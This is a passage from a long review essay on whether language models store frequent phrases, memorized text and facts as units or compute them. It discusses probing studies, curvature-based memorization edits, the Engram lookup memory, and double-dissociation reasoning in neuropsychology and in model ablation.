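Frequency lowered the score in every text model with both probes. Predictability had a large effect in OLMo-3 but an inconsistent one in the smaller models. With the second probe, its effect was too weak to distinguish from zero in the smallest model and reversed in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Houghton and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to predictability grows with scale, but it does not grow steadily among the three models trained on the same text. OLMo-3 differs from them in both size and training data, so either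 difference could explain its much larger effect.

Whisper has an encoder that processes the sound and a decoder that produces the text. With the first probe, both frequency and predictability lowered the score in the decoder, even after the researchers allowed for how long speakers took to say "up". In the encoder, frequency slightly raised the score, and this effect was clearer with a probe that also covered words containing "up". The paper's statement that all models show storage driven by frequency is therefore too strong. The encoder is also the part most comparable to a listener, and the slower detection of "up" was found in listeners.

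### Whole-phrase storage or sensitivity to context

Houghton and colleagues argue that if a model built these phrases from their parts, the vector for "up" should stay the same in every phrase. This requirement is too strict, because attention in a transformer adds information from earlier words to the vector at "up", whether the phrase is common, rare or new. The vector therefore normally changes even when a model combines words by a general procedure.

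Their better argument is that the change grows with frequency. A model that has often processed "pick up" has evidently learned something about that combination, but it might be how "pick" changes the meaning of "up", or which words tend to follow. The words that follow matter especially at the last layer, where the model uses the vector at "up" to predict the next token. The second probe does not fully exclude changes of meaning either. It is trained on examples that include many unrelated words, but the vectors it is tested on can still differ because "up" means something different in "give up".

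"Up" remains easy to recognize in frequent, predictable phrases, although its vector is less like the preposition's. In OLMo-3, the average score with the first probe was 8.25, which corresponds to a probability of 99.97%. For a phrase one standard deviation above average in both frequency and predictability, the estimated score is about 4.5, or 99%. By contrast, at the end of a word such as "northeastern", probes could mostly no longer identify the separate tokens.

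Researchers could test for storage by looking for components whose removal impairs the interpretation of common phrases but not of rare ones built the same way. Houghton and colleagues suggest that storage and general patterns may arise from the same process and lie at two ends of a continuum. They do not claim that a separate store exists.

### Separating a word from its grammatical class

Some of the same researchers then asked what kind of information is specific to a particular combination. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied single words in different grammatical roles, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb. Usage-based theory gives a reason to expect such information even here, because people seem to remember how they have used individual words. For example, English speakers drop the final t or d more often in words that frequently come before a consonant,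 even when no consonant follows.

The researchers averaged a model's vectors for each word in each class over many sentences. They then divided each average into parts:

M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c).

μ is the overall average. The item part, α, is what "walk" adds whether it is a noun or a verb, and the class part, β, is what verbs have in common. The interaction, γ, is whatever remains, which is specific to "walk" as a verb. If the model only added the item part to the class part, γ would be zero. To avoid mistaking chance differences between sentences for an interaction, the researchers estimated each part separately on two halves of the data and counted only what the halves shared.

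They first tried the method on small networks that learned artificial languages with 60 words and four classes. In each language, the probability of the next token depended on

softmax(3 × [a × item + b × class + g × interaction + k × context]),

where the researchers chose the four weights. Setting g to zero produced a language in which no combination of word and class had any special properties. The networks had one hidden layer. In some, this layer was linear, so its output was a weighted sum of its input. The others used ReLU, a common nonlinear step that replaces negative values with zero.

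The ReLU networks often created an interaction from purely additive input, which the linear networks cannot do. In the widest ReLU networks, the interaction made up a median of only 0.56% of the measured structure. Across all ReLU runs without a built-in interaction, however, it was statistically distinguishable from zero in 45%, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

For example, suppose a single hidden unit receives 1 for "walk" and 0 for "look", plus 1 for a verb and 0 for a noun, and then subtracts 1.

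| | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| "walk" as a verb | 1 | 1 |
| "walk" as a noun | 0 | 0 |
| "look" as a verb | 0 | 0 |
| "look" as a noun | −1 | 0 |

Before ReLU, the overall average is 0, "walk" adds 0.5 and the verb class adds 0.5. These add up to 1, which is the value for "walk" as a verb, so the interaction is zero. After ReLU, the overall average is 0.25, and "walk" and the verb class each add 0.25. These add up to 0.75, but the value for "walk" as a verb is still 1, so the interaction is 0.25. The unit now responds specifically to "walk" as a verb, although nobody built in a fact about that combination and the unit has no separate place to store one.

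### The same division in six transformers

Houghton and colleagues next applied the method to three small models trained on the kind of language children encounter and three Pythia models trained on far more text. They used 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs, and 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. The table gives the range, in percent, across the six models at the last layer.

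| Part | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 66–84 | 83–90 |
| Class | 5–10 | 4–8 |
| Interaction | 10–25 | 5–9 |

The interaction was almost absent at the input and grew through the layers. These percentages exclude differences between individual sentences, which account for more than half of the variation in the vectors. The interaction accounts for only 2% to 8% of all variation.

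The item and class parts lay in nearly independent directions, but the interaction overlapped with both more than expected by chance. The interaction also contained information about class. After the researchers removed the item part and the direction shared by all verbs, a probe still distinguished noun uses of a word from verb uses with 90% accuracy in the largest child-language model and 94% in the largest Pythia model, where chance is 50%.

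The interaction could simply reflect the preceding words, since "walk" often follows "the" as a noun and "to" as a verb. To test this, the researchers predicted the interaction from the vector at the preceding word, using a procedure fitted to other words. The prediction accounted for only 8% to 21% of the interaction at the last layer. The rest depends on how the model processes the word itself, which can include a general way of combining words with their contexts.

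The transformers' interaction is much larger than the interaction ReLU networks created from additive input, so part of it probably reflects what the models learned about individual words, such as the different meanings many English words have as nouns and verbs. But a transformer applies nonlinear steps in every layer, so its computation alone may create more interaction than a ReLU network with one hidden layer does. Determining how much of the interaction is learned and how much is a by-product of computation would require a comparable transformer trained on purely additive language.

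Information specific to "walk" as a verb is therefore not enough to infer a separate store, or even that the training text contained anything special about that combination. The frequency effect for "up" is harder to explain by nonlinear steps alone, because there is no reason to expect them to change common phrases more than rare ones. The effect suggests that the models learned from the individual phrases, but this would not require a separate store, since training a single network also adjusts its weights more often for phrases that occur more often.

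## Memorized text and models with a built-in lookup memory

Language models also memorize passages far longer than "pick up" or "kick the bucket". In what researchers call verbatim memorization, a model given the beginning of a text that occurred often in its training data may continue it word for word for dozens of tokens. Unlike text copied from the prompt, this continuation has to come from the model's weights. If recitation and generalization depend on different parts of the weights, removing the part used for recitation should stop it and leave other abilities intact.

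### How much of a recited passage is memorized

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) argued against such a division in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They compared pairs of models that started from the same partly trained version of Pythia and continued training on the same text. One model in each pair also received passages too recent to appear in Pythia's training data, and the other served as the control.

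Later training checkpoints, which were better at predicting text in general, also reproduced longer stretches from memory. In all but one comparison, the models memorized ordinary passages better than the same tokens in shuffled order. Neither result would be expected if a model simply stored each passage as an arbitrary string.

After seeing a new passage once, a model with 6.9 billion parameters could recite at most about 12 tokens of it. The released version of this model seemed to have memorized some rare passages, but 54% of these were templates whose variable content was usually in the prompt, and 17% followed a simple pattern such as a number sequence.

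The researchers next used activation patching to find which recited tokens depend on the prompt that triggers the passage. They replaced vectors in the prompt with vectors from random text, one position and layer at a time. Some recited tokens did not change under any replacement. A closing parenthesis, for example, depended on the opening one instead. A model may therefore memorize only some of a passage and fill in the rest as it would any other text.

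In the smallest models, about a quarter of the recited tokens were ones that the comparison model could also predict. For the others, the researchers transplanted vectors from the model that had memorized the passage into the one that had not. For the MLP in each layer, they calculated

R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none),

where each p is how often the comparison model then produced the next memorized token. For p_out the transplant included the MLP's output. For p_in it included only the input, so the comparison model's own MLP had to do the processing, and for p_none it included neither. If R is close to 1, an MLP that never encountered the passage works just as well.

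R was above 0.5 for most MLPs, and for most attention layers in a similar test. It was only about 0.3 for a few early ones, which probably store some of the memorized information. Recitation therefore shares much, but not all, of its machinery with ordinary prediction.

### Flat and curved directions in the weights

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, had more success separating the two. They looked for directions in the weights rather than individual weights or heads. Moving along one direction changes many weights at once.

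Training reduces a model's loss, the average surprisal of the correct next token. Curvature measures how steeply the loss rises when the weights change slightly in a given direction. For one memorized passage, curvature is high in some directions because exact recitation depends on precise weights. But different passages depend on different directions, so over a large sample of text each of these directions matters only occasionally and looks almost flat. Directions that help with nearly every sentence stay curved. The researchers therefore expected recitation to depend on the directions that look flat across the sample.

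To estimate curvature, they ran about 20 million tokens through the model. At each MLP weight matrix W, they recorded the incoming activations and how sensitive the loss was to each output. From these records they derived a set of input directions v and a set of output directions u, and rewrote the matrix as

W = Σ C(i, j) × u(i) v(j)ᵀ.

Each term responds to one input pattern and produces one output pattern. Its curvature is approximately λ(i) × μ(j), where λ(i) measures how strongly the loss depends on the output pattern and μ(j) measures how strongly the input pattern occurs. The researchers kept the terms with the highest curvature, enough to account for 60% of the total, and set C to zero for the rest. They edited three of the 32 layers in OLMo-2-7b this way.

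They tested the edit on passages the model had memorized from its training text and on famous quotations. The table gives the percentage of continuations that the model reproduced exactly, over 48 tokens for the passages and eight for the quotations. The "trained mask" is a competing method that uses examples of memorized text to learn which weights to switch off.

| Model | Training passages | Quotations |
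|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4 | 16.1 |
| Trained mask | 6.0 | 60.0 |

The figure for the passages exaggerates the effect because a single wrong token counts as failure. A model that got each token right 95% of the time would complete only 9% of the passages (0.95⁴⁸). But it would still complete 66% of the quotations, so the edit does much more than introduce occasional errors.

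The edited model still wrote fluently. Given the start of an Emily Dickinson poem about heaven, it replaced the next words with "go! The Earth—is what I know!" But its perplexity on other text, which measures its uncertainty about the next token, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. A simpler edit, which removed the parts of the weight matrices that contribute least to their output, suppressed recitation about as well, with a similar rise in perplexity. Suppressing recitation therefore doesn't require an edit based on curvature, although the curvature edit did better on quotations in a smaller model.

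### Arithmetic and facts after the edit

Merullo and colleagues then measured how much of its original score the model kept on other tasks.

| Task | Score kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Questions with a source text | 93–99 |
| Factual questions without a source | 74–86 |
| Arithmetic | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16 |

The edit hurt arithmetic more than factual recall. If it had removed retrieval and spared computation, arithmetic should have survived along with logic. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on some related tasks fell even further than the drops in the table, going from 29.2% to 11.6% on multi-step arithmetic.

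General damage to the model does not explain these losses. The trained mask raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did, yet the model kept 90% of its score on a set of math word problems with the mask, compared with 66% after the edit.

The model may have memorized the answers to many small sums, or it may calculate them by a precise procedure that uses weights few other tasks need. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open. In either case, the edit seems to separate widely used directions from narrowly used ones, rather than computation from retrieval.

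The results for facts support this reading. Accuracy at naming who runs a company, one of the rarest kinds of fact tested, fell by 78%, while accuracy at naming a country's largest city barely changed. No rule could produce either kind of fact, so both must come from memory. The researchers estimated how common the facts were from an earlier model with different training data, so their ranking by frequency is approximate.

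An experiment with images gives a cleaner division. The researchers trained a classifier on photographs, 10% of which had random labels that it could only memorize. After a similar edit, the classifier gave the random label for 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the correct label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images also improved. The memorized labels had apparently been overriding the general patterns the classifier had learned, much as a stored irregular form blocks the regular one in words-and-rules theory.

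### Whether the two studies conflict

Recitation could depend on both narrowly used weights and general language ability, in which case both studies are right. Removing the narrowly used weights would stop the recitation even if they do little by themselves.

A model that cannot recite a passage may also still store it. Huang and colleagues tested three earlier methods of making models forget, using prompts that started or stopped at a different point or contained similar words. With two of the methods, the share of passages that the model could recite in full rose from 22% to 56%. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the prompts for their edited model, the average recited stretch grew from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They consider their method more robust than the earlier ones, one of which allowed an increase from 19 to 35 tokens. But the length roughly doubled in both cases, and the models and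 passages differed. They do not claim to have erased the memories, which may return with further training.

They also did not report the opposite edit, which would remove the most curved directions and keep the flat ones. The most curved directions matter most for predicting text in general, so removing them would probably ruin recitation too. This makes a double dissociation hard to obtain with the method.

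*AI Engram* (2026) later developed the idea in theory, using the same approximation of curvature to look for memory traces in ordinary weights. Under simplifying assumptions, it derives that removing a trace is equivalent to one step of training the model to forget. This is a reason for caution in treating a successful removal as evidence of a separate store, because training can change a behavior whether or not it had one.

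*Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) analyzes a small model whose task is to apply two operations in a row. The equation for its output is the sum of two paths:

output = table entry for this pair of operations + result of a general rule.

The table can fit any training set but needs separate parameters for every pair. The rule needs far fewer parameters and also works for new pairs. The two paths develop at different speeds, so weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, can favor the rule if it acts at the right time. The equation has two paths built in, so it can be used to explain how they would compete, but not whether an ordinary transformer has them.

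### How a built-in memory works

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, gave a transformer a separate store on purpose. The researchers, mostly from the Chinese company DeepSeek, argued that ordinary transformers waste layers on recognizing names and fixed phrases. In an earlier study of "Diana, Princess of Wales", a model's vector at "Wales" represented a country in the first two layers, a royal title by layer 4 and Diana herself only at layer 6. Their module, Engram, looks up short sequences of tokens in a table instead. (In the conference version, Cheng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) call it Deep Sparse Embedding.)

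Suppose the model has just read "Princess of Wales", with one token per word. Engram first merges variants of the same token, such as "Apple" and "apple", which shrinks the vocabulary by 23%. It then takes the last two tokens, "of Wales", and the last three, "Princess of Wales".

A table with a row for every possible sequence would be far too large. Engram therefore uses a hash function, a fixed formula that turns any sequence into a row number. Unrelated sequences sometimes get the same row, so Engram uses eight tables for each sequence length, each with its own formula. Two sequences that share a row in one table will rarely share one in the others. Engram joins the 16 rows it finds into one vector, e. The numbers in the rows are weights, which the model learns during training.

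The rows for "by the way" are the same whether the phrase introduces a remark or describes an inn beside a road. A gate therefore decides how much of the retrieved information to use:

gate = σ(h · Ke / √d),

where h is the token's current vector in the residual stream, K is a learned matrix, d is the length of h, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The model rescales h and Ke to a standard size before comparing them. If they match well, the gate is close to 1. Engram multiplies the gate by a second transformation of e, mixes in a little information from nearby earlier positions, and adds the result to the residual stream.

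In Cheng and colleagues' examples, the gate opens widely at the end of "Alexander the Great", "the Milky Way" and "By the way". The model has eight gates for each token, though, and they displayed the ones that best fit this pattern.

Engram resembles a parallel dual-route model, since the lookup and the ordinary layers both operate on every token. But its lookup never fails, because even a completely new sequence leads to some set of rows, which training has filled for other sequences. Only the gate can keep their contents out. Computation does not wait for retrieval to fail, as it does in a serial model, and a successful retrieval does not block it. Later layers continue to process the lookup's output, so that output is not a finished word or meaning.

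Engram can store only short sequences as units, so it has no row for "let the cat out of the bag". At "bag", it can look up only "the bag" and "of the bag".

### Dividing capacity between memory and computation

Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many MLPs, the experts, but applies only a few of them to each token. The idle experts give the model more capacity without more computation, and so do the idle rows of a lookup table. Cheng and colleagues asked how to divide this idle capacity between the two. They kept the total size and the computation per token fixed and set

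memory = (1 − ρ) × idle capacity,

where ρ is the share that goes to experts.

Loss followed a U-shaped curve as ρ varied and was lowest when memory received about 20% to 25% of the idle capacity. For models with about 10 billion parameters, the loss was 1.7248 without memory and 1.7109 near the optimum. Models with only 40% of the idle capacity in experts did about as well as those with experts alone. The researchers argue that a model with too little memory spends layers rebuilding fixed phrases, while one with too much lacks the capacity to handle what depends on context.

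They then trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters each on the same text. One had 72 experts per layer to choose from, and the other had 55 plus an Engram memory of 5.7 billion parameters. The table gives some of their scores in percent.

| Test | Experts only | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| Facts (PopQA) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| Facts (TriviaQA) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
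| Mixed reasoning tasks (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 28.3 | 30.7 |

The paper's abstract puts the gain on MMLU at 3.4 points, but the scores differ by 3.0.

The two factual tests improved less than the reasoning tasks, although a memory might be expected to help most with facts. Cheng and colleagues explain this by saying that the memory frees layers for other work. The vectors in layer 5 of the Engram model were most similar to those in about layer 12 of the other model, as if the Engram model had gained extra depth. However, they compared the vectors at the last token of names, where a lookup should help most, so the result does not show an equal gain for other text.

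### Switching the memory off

To find out what the trained model used its memory for, the researchers set the memory's output to zero and changed nothing else. The model kept only 29% to 44% of its score on factual tests, with the lowest figure on TriviaQA. On reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text provided, it kept 81% to 93%.

The model was trained with its memory always available, so removing it could also disrupt tasks that don't depend on stored facts. The researchers therefore focused on these two kinds of task, where the effect was clearest. The results do not show whether arithmetic would decline along with factual recall, as it did after the curvature edit.

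The model with experts alone scored almost as well on TriviaQA without a lookup memory, so ordinary weights can evidently hold nearly as many of these facts. When a table was available, training put much of the information there, and the rest of the model came to depend on it. The collapse on factual tests when the memory is switched off therefore shows where this model keeps its facts. It doesn't show that facts need a lookup memory, or where a model without one would keep them.

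### Later models with lookup memories

Other developers soon adopted similar designs. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) describes LongCat-Flash-Lite, in which tables for short token sequences hold 31.4 billion of the 68.5 billion parameters. DeepSeek put 196 billion parameters of Engram memory into a model it released in September, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). That version also looks up four-token sequences, and it drops the step that mixed in information from nearby positions because the step helped too little to justify its complexity.

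*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) combines table lookup with a gate like Engram's. *Millie 2* (2026) reports that in one model of that family, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the tables contain 51.2 billion of about 177 billion parameters. *NGM* (2026) adds a memory to an existing model without training by building vectors for short sequences from the model's token vectors.

Lookup tables are appealing partly for practical reasons. The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so a computer can fetch the rows in advance from cheaper memory. When Cheng and colleagues attached a table of 100 billion parameters to a model with 8 billion, the model ran only 2.8% slower. Wide adoption of these tables is therefore weak evidence that language itself divides into retrieval and computation.

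A lookup memory does not always help. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) cites a finding that such memories improve scientific reasoning on some inputs and impair it on others. *Think Twice* (2026) reports that training almost closed the gates in the two Metis-1.6 models, and that removing the memory made hardly any difference. It explains that the first two layers already combined each token with its neighbors before the lookup, so the table added more noise than information. The Metis tables were also much smaller than DeepSeek's, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, and the developers plan a 50-billion-parameter table for rare facts.

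The Metis result illustrates why we can't infer much about an ordinary transformer's structure from the usefulness of a lookup table. Early layers can perform the same function as a table by combining neighboring tokens, using the same kinds of components that process all other text. Engram's gains suggest that ordinary transformers spend some of their computation on recall, and that a table can do part of this recall with less computation. The gains do not imply that those transformers already keep what they recall in a separate store.

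## What selective damage can and cannot show about separate routes

Switching off a lookup memory is easy to interpret because its designers built it as a separate part. In a brain or an ordinary transformer, researchers have to infer the parts from what fails after damage. They usually rely on double dissociations, but a single system can produce those too.

### From damage to mechanisms

The neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the double dissociation in 1955, as Davies (2010) recounts in *Double Dissociation*. Damage to the temporal lobes makes it harder to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. Teuber wanted a second patient with the opposite problem and damage in a different place, to rule out that the visual task was simply easier to disrupt. Later psychologists dropped the condition about place because they were studying the parts of the mind rather than the brain.

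Two patients with memory problems show how persuasive such a pair can be. After surgery, HM could no longer form new long-term memories, but he could still repeat six digits. KF, who had a head injury, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. Under the leading theory, information reached long-term memory through short-term memory, so KF's long-term memory should have failed too. Psychologists moved toward theories with a separate route into long-term memory.

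The inference assumes that damage removes parts of the system without adding new ones or reorganizing the rest.

### One system with opposite patterns of damage

Suppose a single system produces all past tenses and damage reduces its capacity. Scores on irregular verbs fall steadily, while scores on regular verbs stay high at first and then drop sharply. A patient with 80% of the capacity left might get 95% of regular verbs and 80% of irregular verbs right. A patient with 30% left might get 10% and 30% right. The first patient is better at regular verbs and the second at irregular verbs, but they differ only in the amount of damage.

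The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice showed that this explanation fails if each patient also does better than the other on one of the tasks. A single shrinking capacity can't produce such a crossover, because more damage should never improve a score.

Two shared parts can produce one, however. Suppose that parts A and B contribute to every verb, but irregular verbs depend more on A and invented verbs more on B:

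irregular score = 100 × [1 − w × (damage to A) − (1 − w) × (damage to B)],

invented score = 100 × [1 − (1 − w) × (damage to A) − w × (damage to B)].

If w is 1, each kind of verb depends only on its own part, and if w is 0.5, both kinds depend equally on both parts. The table shows the scores after half of one part is lost.

| w | Irregular, A damaged | Invented, A damaged | Irregular, B damaged | Invented, B damaged |
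|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 90 | 90 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

The middle row shows a double dissociation with a crossover, even though every verb uses both parts. In this example, such a result shows that w is greater than 0.5, not that it equals 1. Removing A completely would be more informative, because the score for invented verbs would stay at 100 if w were 1 but fall to 80 if w were 0.8.

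Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, found a case like the one in the middle row, using a network that reads words aloud through their meanings. Connections from the letters produce a first estimate of the meaning, and "clean-up" connections then correct it. Removing 20% of the connections from the letters harmed abstract words more, while removing 70% of the clean-up connections harmed concrete words more. Concrete words had more features of meaning in this network, so they benefited more from the clean-up.

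Some patients read abstract words better than concrete ones, and others show the reverse. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, cites one who read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, and another who read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. Plaut's network has no separate module for each kind of word, though it would be natural to infer one from this contrast. It does have two sets of connections that do different work, and the damage correctly reveals this division. Bullinaria thinks the dispute over Plaut's result is mostly about what "module" means.

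McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, produced an even larger crossover by impairing a past-tense network in two ways. The intact network got all regular verbs and exceptions right. When trained with 80% of its connections missing, it got 75% of regular verbs and 22% of exceptions right. When the regular ending was instead hidden 60% of the time during training, it got 38% of regular verbs and 97% of exceptions right. Hiding the ending did not damage any part of the network, so opposite deficits can arise without damage to two different parts.

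### Double dissociations by chance

In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) produced opposite patterns of impairment through random damage. They trained one network to form plurals and past tenses, then made 1,065 damaged versions, each missing a random 3% of the connections. Some kept most regular verbs but lost many irregular nouns, and others did the reverse. They argued that these cases are the tails of a bell curve, and that patients described in journals also tend to be unusual.

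Plunkett and Bandelow (2006) made a similar argument in *Stochastic approaches to understanding dissociations in inflectional morphology*. According to Davies, they tested 13,720 random lesions, each removing 1% of a network's connections. They counted regular or irregular verbs as intact if the network kept at least 95% of its original score on them, and as impaired if it kept at most half. Irregular verbs were impaired and regular verbs intact in 126 damaged networks, while the reverse occurred in only one.

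This imbalance is evidence for a single system, because a single-system theory predicts that one kind of loss will be much rarer than the other, and a two-route theory gives no reason to expect that. In patients, too, selective loss of irregular verbs is well established, but selective loss of the rule is in doubt.

Bullinaria found that double dissociations from random damage disappear as networks grow, leaving only the pattern in which regular items survive better. In a small network, one connection can contribute so much that removing it changes the output unpredictably. Avoiding this can take tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires. Juola and Plunkett's network had 200 hidden units for 3,226 inflected words, so its size may explain some of its extreme cases. Language models are far larger, but researchers often ablate whole attention heads, and some models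 have only eight per layer.

Bullinaria also warns that effects of frequency can be mistaken for effects of regularity. In a single network, very common irregular items can survive damage that destroys rare regular ones. A fair test therefore has to match regular and irregular verbs for frequency.

Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, looked for Plaut's result in a simpler network with no hidden units. Random damage to the connections from letters to meaning sometimes harmed abstract words more and sometimes concrete words more. Damage to the connections among the meaning units produced only greater harm to concrete words. Damage to a single set of connections can therefore produce both patterns, but the researchers counted any difference between the two kinds of word, however small.

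### The defense of the method

Davies accepts these counterexamples but denies that they refute the method. They would refute a claim that a double dissociation logically proves separate mechanisms, but Davies argues that psychologists instead infer the best available explanation, as other scientists do. Networks like Plaut's add competing explanations, and researchers have to compare the explanations using all the evidence.

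This comparison can take the form of Bayes' theorem, where D is the double dissociation:

Selective damage is evidence for two routes over one only if the observed pattern of damage is more probable with two routes than with one. The ratio of those two probabilities, multiplied by the odds of two routes against one before considering the damage, gives the odds after considering it. A pattern that is equally probable either way leaves the odds unchanged.

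Suppose a double dissociation is 100 times more probable if there are two routes than if there is one, and that other evidence already favors one route by 200 to 1. Observing the double dissociation would be strong evidence for two routes, but it would not settle the question, because one route would still be favored by 2 to 1.

Davies uses Plunkett and Bandelow's results to estimate P(D | one route) at about 1.3 in a million. This is the chance that two randomly chosen damaged networks form the required pair, 2 × (126/13,720) × (1/13,720). But neurologists see many patients and report the striking ones, which makes a chance pair much easier to find. Davies suggests estimating the corresponding probability for two routes by randomly damaging a network with one route trained on regular verbs and another on irregular verbs.

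Teuber's condition about location also helps, because if opposite deficits arise by chance in a single system, the location of the damage should not reliably predict which ability fails. Plunkett and Bandelow agree that damage in separate places strengthens the case for separate mechanisms.

Nick Chater, another critic, rejects any general inference from double dissociations to separate mechanisms but thinks that even a single dissociation can sometimes challenge a theory. For example, patients who can read words but not nonwords are a problem for some single-network models of reading.

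### Removing parts of a language model

Language models should suit this method better than patients do. Researchers can choose exactly what to remove and can damage identical copies of one model in different ways. But the result depends on which parts they remove and what they put in their place.

Researchers often choose which parts of a model to damage by the effect they want to study. For example, Oh and colleagues chose their idiomatic heads by the effect of removing them, so finding that effect again in the same sentences would add little. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) similarly selects components by their association with two kinds of aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. This objection applies less to Feucht and colleagues, who chose heads by their copying scores and then tested them on other tasks.

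Even when damage has a similar effect on new items, it may not show what information the damaged units carry. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) had a small Qwen model choose between two capital cities and selected 12 units in its MLPs that strongly affected the answers. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, and by 24% on new questions. Zeroing random units had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 units' values with their values from other questions also barely changed the preference. Their values were nearly constant across questions, so the units carried a signal the model needed but apparently no information about particular capitals.

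Replacing a component's output with an average can be better than replacing it with zero, but averages have problems too. If a head outputs +1 for some texts and −1 for others, its average is 0, which it might never produce in use, so later layers could receive a value they never encountered in training. The average also depends on which texts are used. Oh and colleagues averaged over idiom sentences, which preserves anything those sentences have in common.

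Studies of selective damage also need to control for severity. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compares damage to comprehension and production, and measures severity by how much each ablation changes the model's next-token probabilities. Its researchers withdrew a statistic linking the two kinds of damage because a term shared by both scores explained the result.

Other components may also compensate for the missing one. Yavuz cites earlier findings of backup heads, which take over when the main heads fail, and of a "Hydra effect", in which later layers make up for a removed layer. If either of two heads can do a job, removing them one at a time may have no effect, and both will seem irrelevant. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can be highly redundant in this way and still lose a specific function when a few critical components fail.

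### Several circuits for one behavior

Even a complete circuit may be only one of several that reproduce a behavior. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) examined small networks trained on simple logical tasks and found many circuits that reproduced the behavior perfectly. A single circuit could also have several valid interpretations.

Yavuz found similar redundancy in three language models that answered two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is?" Replacing the values of 12 units with those from the simpler first question, "Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?", usually switched the model's preferred answer to the intermediate one, such as "France" instead of "Paris". In 17 of the 28 cases where the answer switched, either of two smaller groups with no units in common could cause the switch.

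*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different circuits mean different mechanisms. Five Pythia models copied random tokens, some common in the training data and some rare. An automated search produced 75 circuits, which looked specialized for common or rare tokens. But circuits found with tokens from one frequency group also worked on the other groups. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A researcher who compared only the circuits' components might have concluded that the models retrieve common tokens and compute rare ones.

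The same tests can detect two mechanisms when they exist. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. The models either copied a token from the prompt or ignored the prompt and answered from a memorized list. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the circuit tests detected the difference.

However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that reasonable changes in the analysis led to circuits that did not perform the same function, so circuits are not always interchangeable.

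An apparent division can also be one-sided. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) compares components for rules based on phrase structure with components for artificial rules based on word position. In English and Italian, ablating one set of components affected sentences with phrase-structure rules differently from ablating the other. The two ablations did not differ significantly in their effects on the word-position rules (p = 0.73 and 0.33), so these results do not form a double dissociation.

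### Where the comparison with people fails

Human evidence about retrieval and computation is mostly about time, such as how quickly people respond or whether a meaning is active 300 ms after a phrase ends. Evidence from models is mostly about layers, which run in order, so layer 2 can use what layer 1 produced but not the reverse. We can't infer how long retrieval takes from this order, because every token passes through all the layers.

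The order of layers also differs from the order of words. If a model processes "let the cat out of the bag" one token at a time, it finishes the last layer at "cat" before it starts the first layer at "bag". The configuration hypothesis concerns the word at which a person recognizes an idiom, so finding the figurative meaning in an early layer at "bag" does not show early recognition in this sense.

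The word "route" also means something different in a transformer. In the dual-route reading program, each route has its own connections until the two meet at the speech sounds. In a transformer, all components share the residual stream, so removing a concept head changes the input to all later components, including token heads. A route in a transformer is therefore a set of components that affects one kind of output more than another.

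Such a pattern can still be highly selective. Gomes points out, for example, that the residual stream in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, but each head can read from and write to only 256 of them. Two sets of heads could therefore use mostly different directions. But ablating a head cuts all its connections at once, so it can't show which ones mattered. Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection from a circuit's components, instead of only the selected ones, could raise its measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

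Models also learn from far more text than people do. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would read about 7 billion words in 80 years. Llama-3-8b was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, which is over 1,000 times as much. A phrase that occurs once in every billion words would reach this reader about seven times and the model more than 10,000 times. The model would benefit much more from storing it, so finding that a model stores a regular phrase is only weak evidence that people do.

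The difference in how much text models and people are exposed to also complicates the evidence for separate copying routes. Even Pythia, in which the routes were least distinct, trained on about 30 times as much text as the tireless reader would cover. If the routes separate only after trillions of tokens, people must have developed separate routes in some other way.

### Evidence that would favor two routes

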